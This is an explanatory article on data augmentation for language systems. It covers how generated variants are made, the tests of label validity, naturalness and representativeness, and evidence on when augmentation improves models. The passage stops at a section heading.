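# Data augmentation for robust language systems, and the problem of unrealistic examples

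## What is data augmentation for language, and what makes a generated example realistic?

Data augmentation means adding generated examples to a machine learning dataset instead of collecting more real ones. For language, a program might add typing errors to a sentence, replace a word with a synonym, translate a film review into French and back, or prompt a large language model to write a similar review. Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (natural language processing), describe the goal as making training data more diverse without directly collecting more. Developers also use generated examples to test a finished system on wordings missing from their collected data. The original collected example is called the *seed example*, the new text is a *variant* of it, and a single defined change, such as a typo or a synonym, is a *perturbation*.

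Data augmentation came to language from image recognition. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a five-year shift in research towards using large language models to generate data. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), simple word edits such as random insertions, deletions and synonym swaps worked for small text classifiers but often make large language models worse.

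### What collected data leave out

The language systems discussed here learn from pairs of an input text and a *label*, the correct answer for that text. These pairs make up the *training set*. Developers keep a separate *test set* to measure how well the trained system handles new texts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that the test set should reflect the language of the intended use, so a speech recogniser for chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures.

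Two tasks recur in this literature. In *sentiment classification*, the system labels a text positive or negative according to the opinion it expresses, so "This movie had terrible acting" is negative. In *natural language inference*, the system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

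The soccer pair comes from SNLI, a collection of 570,152 pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that must be true of the photo, one that might be true and one that cannot be true. SNLI's successor, MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government documents and fiction. Only five of the ten genres appear in its training set.

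*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it meets later. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM, one of the best inference models of the time, got 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs right after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MNLI. MNLI's training set is somewhat smaller, but that probably explains little of the 26-point gap; SNLI's photo captions are an unfamiliar kind of text to a model trained on MNLI. Yet the same MNLI-trained model scored 72.3% on the MNLI genres it had trained on and 72.1% on the five it had not. A shift that looks large to a human reader may barely affect a model's accuracy, and it is hard to know which shifts matter without measuring them. *Robustness* is the ability to keep answering correctly when inputs differ from the training data in ways that should not matter, or that matter in a known way.

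Collecting more text narrows these gaps but does not close them, because most of what language allows is rare. Under Zipf's law, the second most frequent word in a long text occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* shows that frequency falls even more steeply among rare words. In the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English, about half of the 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once. Specific combinations of words are rarer still. Shakespeare's 29,066 distinct words could form some 845 million two-word sequences, but only about 300,000 of those occur in his works. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give usable counts for whole sentences, since people keep inventing new ones.

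Grammar also has a long tail of rare constructions. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) searched a corpus of 11.5 million utterances for phrases like "a beautiful five days", where most speakers would say "five beautiful days", and found 2,448, or about 0.02%. Language models can still learn such rare phrases. Small models trained on this corpus preferred the correct phrase to all four of its garbled versions in about 70% of test items, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the researchers deleted every instance from the corpus and trained again, the figure was still 47%, apparently because the models generalised from more common relatives such as "a few days".

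The source of a dataset also limits what it covers. SNLI consists of descriptions of photographs, and Williams and colleagues observe that references to time ("yesterday"), belief ("know") and obligation ("should") are so rare in it that a model can ignore all three without lowering its score.

### Shortcuts

Missing examples also leave a model's wrong rules uncontradicted. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) give the pair "man bites dog" and "dog bites man", which share every word although neither follows from the other. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words will get this pair wrong but do very well on most collected data.

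*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation only in the premise ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could handle them with a second simple rule about the word "not". That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of 392,702, that neither rule explains. McCoy and colleagues then used templates to write pairs that break the word-overlap rule, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" with "The actor paid the judge". Four models that scored well on MNLI's own test set got under 10% of such pairs right in most cases, where guessing would have got 50%. These figures are for 2019 models and are now dated, but the problem of models learning a rule that their training data rarely contradicts is more general.

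Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, supply the vocabulary. An *intended feature* is the property on which the right answer really depends, here who did what to whom. A *shortcut feature* is a property that predicts the answer in the training data, and in test data of the same origin, but fails elsewhere. In their toy demonstration every star sat in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in the other two corners. The network learned the corners and ignored the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance once the positions varied. Nothing in the training pictures could have told it that shape was the point. (Other papers say "strong" or "robust" for intended features, and "weak" or "spurious" for shortcuts.)

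Augmentation is one way to supply the missing information. Jha and colleagues use *counterexample* to mean a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a star in the top left corner or a "man bites dog" pair with its correct label.

### The formal statement

Training is a search for the model settings, written θ, that make the average error on the training set small. If L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label, then ordinary training on n collected pairs (x, y) minimises

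$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i).$$

Augmentation puts an average over variants in the place of each collected pair:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[L(\theta;\,t(x_i),\,r_t(y_i))\big].$$

Here t is a change from a chosen set, Q sets how often each change is used, and r_t is the rule for the label, which usually leaves y unchanged. Suppose the set has two members, "do nothing" and "replace *males* with *men*", with equal chances. The soccer pair then contributes the average of the losses on its original and new wordings. In practice, the training program takes a small batch of examples at each step, applies a random change to each and adjusts θ based on the result, rather than computing the full average.

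Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, analyse this average for changes that leave the overall distribution of the data the same. Mirroring photographs comes close to meeting this condition, because a mirrored cat is still a cat and the new image is about as likely as the original. There are exceptions, such as a "b", which becomes a "d" when mirrored. In a small experiment, randomly flipping images raised a standard network's test accuracy, most of all when training data were scarce. Chen and colleagues prove that when the distribution stays exactly the same, averaging makes what the model learns depend less on which examples happen to be in the sample. When the changes shift the distribution slightly, averaging also introduces a bias, which grows with the distance between real and transformed data and can outweigh the gain.

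Most edits to text fall on the bad side of that line. An image can be rotated by one degree, but the smallest possible edit to a sentence changes a character or a word, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning. The theory also does not strictly cover such edits, because it assumes that each change can be undone by another change in the set, as one rotation can undo another. A rule that deletes random words does not have this property.

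Pluščec and Šnajder (2023) insist in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* that when a change alters the answer, r_t has to record how. One method in their survey swaps subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". If the original sentence was an entailed hypothesis, the new one is not, and the rule should change the label. But this rule does not suit every verb. "The actor met the judge" still entails "The judge met the actor", so the label should stay the same.

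### Three tests of realism

*Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021) requires variants to be "valid", meaning that they could belong to the distribution of the original data and, in classification, that they keep the original label. Validity combines separate requirements, and a variant can fail any one of them while meeting the others. They correspond roughly to the parts of the formula: r_t should give the right label, t(x) should read like something a person wrote, and Q should yield the mix found in real use.

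*Label validity* is whether the answer attached to a variant is correct for it. Suppose a method changes the negative review "This movie had terrible acting" to "This movie had terrific acting" but keeps the label "negative". The new sentence is fluent and resembles real reviews, but its label is wrong, so a model that trains on it learns something false. Pluščec and Šnajder use the term *safety* for the probability that a given method preserves the label. They note that safer methods are not always better, since random swaps and deletions have improved models more than synonym replacement has, despite putting labels at more risk.

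Whether a label is correct depends on agreement between readers, so a generator cannot be held to a stricter standard than the people who label its seed examples. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. All five labels matched for 58% of the pairs, and for 2%, no label received three votes. Readers can choose different labels because they interpret a pair differently. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, but is neutral to it if they are about different boats.

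*Naturalness* is whether readers would think a person wrote the variant. One experiment on Twitter messages replaced words with their nearest neighbours in a numerical map of word meanings, and turned "Being late is terrible" into "Being behind are bad". The message is still a complaint, so a negative label still holds, and short complaints about lateness are common on Twitter, but the wording doesn't sound like a person's. A variant can contain errors and still be natural, as long as they are the kind people make, such as typos and dropped words.

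*Representativeness* is whether a set of variants, taken as a whole, has the kinds and proportions of examples found in real use. "I sat through a terrible three hours" is good English and clearly negative, but it uses the same construction as "a beautiful five days", which Misra and Mahowald found about once in 4,700 utterances. If a generator uses this construction in one review in ten, every review can be natural and correctly labelled while the set as a whole does not resemble real reviews. Feng and colleagues argue that variants should differ enough from the originals to discourage memorisation, but stay close enough that the model still learns from the same kind of text.

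The excess may be deliberate in a training set, since anyone trying to break the word-overlap shortcut wants more "man bites dog" pairs than MNLI supplies, but in a test set it distorts the score. Suppose a model misjudges half of all sentences with the "terrible three hours" construction and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 5% on a test set where the construction appears in a tenth of the examples, but 0.01% on text where it appears at its natural rate of 0.02%.

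## How are the variants made?

*Contextual Augmentation* (Kobayashi, 2018) explains one way of varying a text using the sentence "The actors are fantastic", which is labelled "positive" in a collection of film reviews. The sentence is short enough to illustrate each of the common methods.

### Random edits

Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which Jason Wei and Kai Zou introduced in 2019, makes four kinds of edit:

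- *Synonym replacement* puts a synonym in the place of a randomly chosen word: "The thespians are fantastic".
- *Random insertion* adds a synonym of some word at a random position: "The actors are thespians fantastic".
- *Random swap* exchanges two words: "The fantastic are actors".
- *Random deletion* drops words: "The actors are".

The rate α controls how heavily each sentence is edited. For the first three operations, the number of edits is α times the number of words, so α = 0.1 means two edits in a 20-word sentence. Deletion drops each word with probability α. At α = 0.1, a four-word sentence such as "The actors are fantastic" would get 0.4 synonym replacements, but Wei and Zou's published code, *eda nlp*, always makes at least one, so even the mildest setting changes a quarter of the words.

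The synonyms usually come from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups English words by sense. For "actor" it lists "histrion", "player", "thespian" and "role player" under one sense, and "doer" and "worker" under another. EDA does not work out which sense a sentence uses, so it can turn "The actors are fantastic" into "The workers are fantastic". That variant does no harm in a sentiment classifier's training set. But WordNet also groups "fantastic" with "grotesque", in the sense of ludicrously odd. EDA copies the seed's label to every variant, so "The actors are grotesque" would enter the training set as a positive review.

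The other operations can also make the label wrong. Deletion can turn "The actors are fantastic" into "The actors are", which keeps its positive label although the only word of opinion is gone. Swapping "impact" and "movie" turns the negative phrase "a small impact with a big movie" into praise, an example from Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, object that deletion loses information. They insert only punctuation marks ("The actors, are ; fantastic"), which keeps every word in its original order. *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) points out that EDA can also return a duplicate of the original sentence, when a word has no synonym or when a second swap undoes the first.

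Random edits can add rare words such as "histrion" to a dataset, along with missing and jumbled words. They are poor at producing rare constructions that people use, because these take several coordinated changes. To turn "five beautiful days" into "a beautiful five days", a program has to swap two words and add "a", which is not a synonym of any other word.

### Back-translation

Back-translation rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. One model translates "The actors are fantastic" into French as "Les acteurs sont fantastiques", and a second translates that into English, perhaps as "The actors are great".

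If both models always chose the likeliest next word, the result would often be the original sentence. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, therefore draw words at random, using a *temperature* τ that adjusts the probability p of each word w:

$$p_\tau(w)\propto p(w)^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose the second model gives "fantastic" a probability of 80% and "great" 20%. At a temperature of τ = 1, the program draws them at those rates. At τ = 0.5 the rates are 94% and 6%, and as τ approaches zero it always picks "fantastic". Xie and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 gave paraphrases identical to the original and a temperature of 1 gave varied but barely readable ones. They used values from 0.7 to 0.9.

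The variant inherits the seed's label, on the assumption that translating the seed into another language and back preserves its meaning. Whether it does so well enough depends on the task. *MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) gives the example of a news item about oil prices, which had risen on fears of "a winter fuel supply crunch". Translated into German and back, the crunch became "a winter slump". Translated into Russian and back, it became "a winter reduction in U.S. oil inventories", although the original does not mention the United States. Both variants are still business news, so a topic label holds. In natural language inference, however, the original does not entail the variant made through Russian, and a program that assumed it did would produce a wrong label.

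Back-translation also gives little control over which words are kept. Xie and colleagues note that this matters in topic classification, where a few keywords can decide the answer. For such tasks, they instead score each word by how frequent it is in the text and how rare it is in the whole collection, and mostly replace words with low scores. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes back-translation as unsuitable for tasks that label individual words, such as marking the names in a sentence, because it is not obvious which new word should inherit which old word's label.

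The method is good at supplying ordinary alternative wordings. It is less suited to typos, slang and unusual constructions, because translation models mostly produce standard written language and tend to remove these features. It also depends on good translation models for the language. Where translation is poor, its errors carry over into the augmented data, according to *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe.

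### Filling in blanks

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. To make a variant, a program hides one word of the seed, gets the model's probability for each word in its vocabulary, and uses those probabilities to draw a replacement. Kobayashi, who used an early model of this general kind, points out that "actors" in "The actors are fantastic" has many good replacements that are not synonyms, such as "characters", "movies", "stories" and "songs", all of which keep the review positive.

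Hiding "fantastic" is riskier because "bad" and "terrible" fit "The actors are ___" as well as "good" and "entertaining" do. A model given only the surrounding words may therefore replace praise with criticism. Kobayashi addresses this by also giving the model the label y, so that it estimates p(w | context, y) instead of p(w | context). With the label "positive", likely replacements for "fantastic" included "funny", "honest", "good" and "entertaining". With "negative", they included "tired", "forgettable", "bad" and "dull".

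Researchers have supplied the label in several ways. BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018, marks each word with a code showing whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. In *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018) replace this code with one for the label, train the model to fill blanks in the labelled dataset, then use it to replace one or two words per sentence. Kumar and colleagues write the label in front of the text, as in "positive the actors are fantastic", which also works for models without BERT's sentence codes, such as BART and GPT-2. BART can fill a single blank with several words, so it can change the length of a sentence. GPT-2 generates text from left to right, and when it started from the label alone, the text often did not match the label. Supplying the first three words of the seed sentence helped, but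 in a four-word sentence that leaves only one word to vary.

*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) notes that conditioning on the label may fail to preserve it when the model has little labelled data to learn from, which is when developers most want augmentation. The label can also change even when the words that express an opinion are protected. For example, Kobayashi's model proposed "no" as one replacement for "the", which turns "The actors are fantastic" into a negative review, "No actors are fantastic".

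Replacing one word at a time leaves a sentence's grammar largely unchanged, and high-probability words are mostly common ones. Developers can deliberately favor rare words instead. Kobayashi describes earlier work on machine translation, by Fadaee and colleagues, that accepted only rare replacements. In translation the "label" is the translated sentence, so the program had to change the matching word there too.

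### Templates and grammar rules

A template is a sentence with slots. "The [people] are [praise]" gives "The dancers are superb", and "I would not call the [people] [praise]" gives "I would not call the actors fantastic". Whoever writes a template labels it once, here positive for the first and negative for the second. McCoy and colleagues used this method to write their pairs against the word-overlap rule.

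One template can make 100 sentences from ten nouns and ten adjectives, and its author can include any construction, such as "a fantastic three hours", as often as they like. But a template cannot supply a construction its author did not think of. The sentences also resemble each other closely, so a model may learn to recognise the template instead of the construction. Random fillings can also be odd, for example when an adjective meant for actors is combined with a noun for furniture.

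A program can use grammar rules to change an existing sentence according to its structure. Feng and colleagues describe *dependency tree morphing*, a method by Şahin and Steedman. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, first works out which words depend on which. A second program then swaps phrases that depend on the same word, or deletes some of them. Swapping the phrases on either side of "are" in the seed sentence "The actors are fantastic" gives "Fantastic are the actors". Deleting "in this film" could turn "The actors in this film are fantastic" into the seed sentence.

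This method is most useful for languages with rich systems of word endings, such as the Baltic and Slavic languages. The endings show who did what to whom, so the word order can change while the meaning stays the same. In English, the same change turns "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Parsing errors are another risk, especially on unusual sentences.

A rule can also correct proportions in the data without adding new constructions. Feng and colleagues describe swapping "he" and "she" in a copy of the training data and training on both versions. If the collected texts mostly call doctors "he", the combined set uses "he" and "she" for them equally often.

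### Mixing two examples

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, create a new example by averaging two existing ones, both the inputs x and the labels y:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The program draws the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, at random from a distribution called Beta(a, a). With a = 1 every weight is equally likely, while a small value of a makes weights near 0 or 1 more likely, which leave the mixture close to one of the originals. For two classes, the label "positive" is written as (1, 0) and "negative" as (0, 1), so mixing the positive "The actors are fantastic" with the negative "The plot is dull" at λ = 0.7 gives the label (0.7, 0.3).

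Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with images, which are grids of numbers and can be averaged directly. No English word lies 70% of the way from "dull" to "fantastic", so *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2019) averages vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. One version combines the two sentences position by position, padding the shorter one with zeros. It adds 0.7 times the vector for "fantastic" to 0.3 times the vector for "dull". The other version represents each sentence as a single vector and averages the two. *MixText*, by Chen and colleagues, runs both sentences separately through the lower layers of BERT, mixes them at layer 7, 9 or 12, and passes the mixture through any remaining layers.

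*Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* describes the result of mixing two seed sentences as a virtual embedding. Guo and colleagues leave open what a mixed sentence would look like. Because the result is not a text, no reader can judge whether it is natural. It also cannot contain a rare word or construction that both seeds lack.

The label can still be wrong, because the formula assumes that the correct answer changes in proportion to the input. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the square of the input. Mixing −1 and 1 at λ = ½ gives an input of 0. Its label is 1, because both original inputs have the label 1, but the correct answer is 0. The label for this pair is too high by ⅔ on average over all values of λ.

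Negation causes the same trouble in sentences. "The actors are really good" and "The actors are not bad" are both positive reviews, while "The actors are not good" and "The actors are really bad" are both negative. Mixing either pair word by word at λ = ½ combines "really" with "not" in the fourth position and "good" with "bad" in the fifth. The two mixtures are therefore exactly the same list of numbers, but one is labeled "positive" and the other "negative".

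### Searching for a model's mistakes

An *adversarial example* is a variant that someone has searched for because it makes a particular model err. If V(x) is the set of permitted variants of a text x, the search looks for the one with the greatest loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{x'\in V(x)}{\arg\max}\;L(\theta;\,x',\,y).$$

For word substitution, V(x) might contain every sentence made by replacing words with near-synonyms. If each word in "The actors are fantastic" had ten substitutes, there would be 11⁴ = 14,641 sentences, counting the original, and the number grows exponentially with length. A simple search instead takes one word at a time, tries its ten substitutes, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. It stops once the model's answer changes. This takes at most 40 trials here and might produce "The thespians are fantastical".

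The label again comes from the seed, but it is more likely to be wrong than under random editing. Suppose the list of substitutes includes "grotesque". A good model will classify "The actors are grotesque" as negative, and the search will record this correct answer as a mistake. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, these false ones are likely to form a larger share of what the search finds.

Substitution is one of several changes a search can make. Feng and colleagues also describe adversarial examples that add a distracting sentence to a passage before asking a question about it. These searches can find rare weaknesses that nobody thought to write a template for, as long as a permitted change exposes them. They don't show how often people write such sentences, because the search selects variants for their effect on one model.

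### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can make many of these changes from a written instruction. Given the seed and a request to reword it, a model might return "The cast is superb". *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) describes three ways to organise the process:

- AugGPT prompts a model to rephrase each training sentence in several ways.
- GPT3Mix puts a few randomly chosen seeds into the prompt, and the model writes new text influenced by all of them.
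- LLM2LLM trains a classifier, collects the examples it gets wrong, and has a language model generate new examples from them. It then repeats the cycle.

A paraphrase, such as one made by back-translation, keeps the seed's label. A new example needs a label from elsewhere, usually from the prompt ("write a negative review of the acting"), and the text may not fit it. For instance, "The actors do their best with a thin script" criticises the film but is kind to the actors. Kumar and colleagues describe another approach, which is to generate ten times as many examples as needed and keep those that a classifier labels most confidently. This probably discards difficult examples as well as mislabelled ones.

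A developer can prompt a language model for a rare construction. For example, "Write a positive review that contains two negative words" might produce "There isn't a bad actor in it" without a template. But the developer has to know what the data lacks, and the model determines whatever the prompt doesn't specify, including topic, length and tone. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) identifies the diversity and quality of generated data as a crucial challenge for the method.

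### NL-Augmenter

Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) gathered many of these methods into one open-source library, *NL-Augmenter*. They invited people to submit short programs with test cases, offered co-authorship in return, and published 117 *transformations* and 23 *filters*.

A transformation takes a text and returns one or more changed texts. For example, one transformation imitates typing errors, changing "The actors are fantastic" to "The actprs are fantastic". Another imitates the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Fantastic, the actors are"). Others replace letters with similar-looking ones, change names and places, or mix two languages. A filter takes a text and returns "true" or "false", depending on whether the text has some property, such as containing a number, being a yes/no question or staying under a certain length. A filter for texts of fewer than five words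 would return "true" for "The actors are fantastic".

Filters avoid most problems of realism because they select from the collected examples without changing their wording or labels. But they cannot find more examples than the dataset contains. A filter could pick out the 261 pairs in MNLI's training set that contradict the word-overlap rule, but a developer who wanted 10,000 would have to generate the rest.

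Contributors also tagged the transformations by type and likely effect. The catalogue covers language unevenly, with 44 tags for transformations of words, 6 for characters, 3 for syntax, 2 for word order and 25 for a mixture of levels. For naturalness, 18 tags mark a transformation as always preserving it, 45 as possibly impairing it and 8 as always impairing it. Dhole and colleagues caution that contributors assigned many tags by hand, perhaps inconsistently.

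### Methods in current use

Researchers still use and study the older methods alongside language models. *Transplant Then Regenerate* compares its own technique with both EDA and back-translation, and *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* compares back-translation with generation by a language model. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* reports that researchers also use back-translation to improve the instructions used to train large language models. Mixup was still a subject of theoretical work in May 2026.

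Some researchers now apply the old edits to the inputs of large language models. *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs* (2025) studies how to estimate a model's confidence in its answers by editing questions in mathematics, law and general reasoning. It uses synonym replacement, random insertion and back-translation through French. For methods with an adjustable editing rate, it sets the rate on a separate set of questions before the test.

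| Method | Source of the label | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Data Augmentation | Seed example | Loss of a key word; synonym in the wrong sense | Almost none; needs a synonym list |
| Back-translation | Seed example | Changed details; loss of unusual wording | Two translation models |
| Masked replacement | Seed example | A word that fits but reverses the answer | One language model |
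| Masked replacement with the label | Seed's label, as an input to the model | Weak grip on the label when examples are few | One language model, plus training on labelled data |
| Templates | Author of the template | Monotony; gaps where the author had no idea | Author's time |
| Grammar rules | Seed example, or the rule itself | Parsing errors; reversed roles in English | A parser, plus time to write rules |
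| Mixup | Weighted average of two labels | Answers that do not change in proportion to the input | Almost none; needs access to the network's internal numbers |
| Adversarial substitution | Seed example | Real changes of meaning that look like model errors | Many trials of the model per text |
| Prompted paraphrase | Seed example | Drift in meaning; repetitive wording | At least one language-model call per batch |
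| Prompted new example | Prompt or a classifier | Text that does not fit its label | Language-model calls, plus any checking |

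## When does augmentation improve a model, and when does it do nothing?

Augmentation raises accuracy most when labelled examples are scarce and the model was not pretrained on general text. With thousands of labelled examples, or a model that already handles the language well, published gains are mostly close to zero and sometimes negative. The theories of why augmentation works partly explain this pattern.

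### Why variants can help

One theory treats variants as noise that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied networks whose inputs are lists of numbers, and added a small random amount ξ to each number every time an example came up in training. The effect is easiest to see in a model that multiplies one input x by a weight w to predict a target t. If ξ averages zero and has variance η², the average squared error is

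$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\xi)-t)^2\big]=(wx-t)^2+\eta^2w^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on w, which sets how strongly the output responds to the input. Bishop showed that when the noise is small, much the same holds for a network with many inputs and outputs. Training with noise then amounts to minimising

$$E+\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2_{x=x_q}.$$

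Here E is the ordinary error on n examples, and each derivative measures how much output k changes when input i of example q changes slightly. Statisticians call the use of such a penalty *regularisation*.

The proof assumes tiny changes and plenty of data, and text augmentation usually involves neither, but the idea probably still applies. Suppose three of 500 training reviews mention Tuesday, and all three are negative. A network can lower its training error by treating "Tuesday" as a sign of a bad film. Random deletion removes the word from some copies of these reviews but keeps the label, so the network has to classify those copies using other words. Chen, Dobriban and Lee's proof about averaging over harmless changes is based on the same intuition.

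Variants can also cover inputs that the collected data lack, such as a review that uses the word "thespians". *Text Augmentation in a Multi-Task View* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this assumes similar examples are about equally likely in real use, so a variant close to a collected example is probably an input the model could receive. The assumption is doubtful for text, because one word can separate praise from criticism.

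### Affinity and diversity

How different should a variant be from its seed? Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two measures, which they tested on images. *Affinity* is how little the variants shift the data from the model's point of view. To measure it, a researcher trains a model m on unaltered examples, then compares its accuracy A on held-out examples D with its accuracy on variants D′ of the same examples:

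$$\text{affinity}=A(m,D')-A(m,D).$$

If a sentiment model gets 90% of held-out reviews right and 84% of their variants, the affinity is −6 points. An affinity of zero means that any shift in the data doesn't affect the model's accuracy. *Diversity* is the model's average loss on the variants after training on them, so it is high when the variants are hard to fit.

A useful variant needs some affinity and some diversity. Leaving the data unchanged gives a perfect affinity of zero but adds no information. Blanking out every word gives high diversity, because no model can fit the result, but the model learns nothing from it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried 204 changes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 223 on the larger ImageNet. Neither measure predicted accuracy alone, but at a given level of one, more of the other generally helped. Some changes that helped were quite unrealistic.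 Blanking out a square of the picture cut affinity by more than 15 points, yet training with it raised test accuracy by more than two points over the 89.7% baseline. *DivAug* (2021), another study of images, found that more of one measure tends to mean less of the other, and suggests that some balance between them may work best.

The number of distinct examples also mattered. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues changed each picture once and reused the result throughout training, almost every type of change did worse than no augmentation. Making a new random change each time a picture was used always did better than reusing the same one.

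Both measures have a weakness when used on text, because they are calculated as if the copied label were correct. "The actors are grotesque", labelled "positive", lowers affinity and raises diversity, just as an unusual but correctly labelled review does, so researchers can't tell the two apart from these measures alone.

### How large are the gains?

In *EDA*, Wei and Zou (2019) tested their random edits on five classification tasks with two kinds of network, a recurrent one (LSTM), which processes a text word by word, and a convolutional one (CNN), which picks out short phrases. The edits raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. Augmented models trained on half the data reached 88.6%, slightly above the best unaugmented result on all of it (88.3%).

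Neither network was a *pretrained* language model, one that has already learned to predict words in a large body of general text. Wei and Zou expected their method to do little for such models. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested BERT and two later models, XLNet and RoBERTa, on six datasets. They compared random edits, back-translation through German and no augmentation when *fine-tuning* each model, which means training it further on labelled examples. They gave each condition the same number of trials to find good settings.

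| Model | Pretrained? | Gain with 500 examples | Gain with 2,000 | Gain with full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| CNN | No | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | Yes | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | Yes | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The gains are in percentage points. The first two rows come from Wei and Zou's five tasks, and the others from Longpre and colleagues' six datasets, whose full training sets held 3,900 to 8,700 examples. The figures for pretrained models are, if anything, too high, because they use the better of the two augmentation methods. MNLI also raises BERT's average considerably, which would be well below one point without it.

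Longpre and colleagues think these edits add little to a pretrained model because its pretraining text already contained most of the words and sentence structures that synonyms and translations introduce. They collected film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation and that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews were full of odd phrasing and rare vocabulary. A hundred of them contained 206 words that appeared in no other reviews, compared with an average of 116 for a random hundred. XLNet and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, also gained less from augmentation. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, but the explanation fits the rest of the findings well. It implies that augmentation should still help a pretrained model when it adds patterns that matter to the task but are missing from the pretraining text.

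An ordinary accuracy test could fail to show that benefit. Longpre and colleagues drew their training and test examples from the same datasets, as is usual in this kind of study. If few test reviews contain typos, making a model much better at handling them will barely change its score.

Augmentation does not guarantee a gain even when the dataset is very small. In *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on ten labelled examples per class, using ten augmentation methods on 11 datasets. No method was best on every dataset. Replacing uninformative words raised accuracy on Yahoo questions from 56.6% to 59.3%, but all ten methods lowered it on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. All ten also lowered the score on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. This is unsurprising, since a program that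 copies the original sentence's label to the altered one would mark "The fantastic are actors" as grammatical.

Most of these differences are too small to trust. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment with only three samples of training data, and the Yahoo scores have margins of error of about nine points. On MNLI, every method scored between 32% and 36%, and guessing gets about 33%, so the ranking means little.

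Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, compared 12 methods on three tasks, using GPT-2 and a large version of BERT. They scored the models by *F1*, which combines what share of a class's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. On the full datasets of a few thousand examples, all 12 methods lowered both models' average scores when variants were mixed with the originals. With a tenth of the data, nine methods improved BERT, by at most about one point, and all 12 made GPT-2 worse. Okimura and colleagues suggest that some variants inevitably carry wrong labels. A model short of data may gain more from the extra examples than it loses to the errors, but with enough real examples only the errors make a difference.

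### Why deletion can beat synonyms

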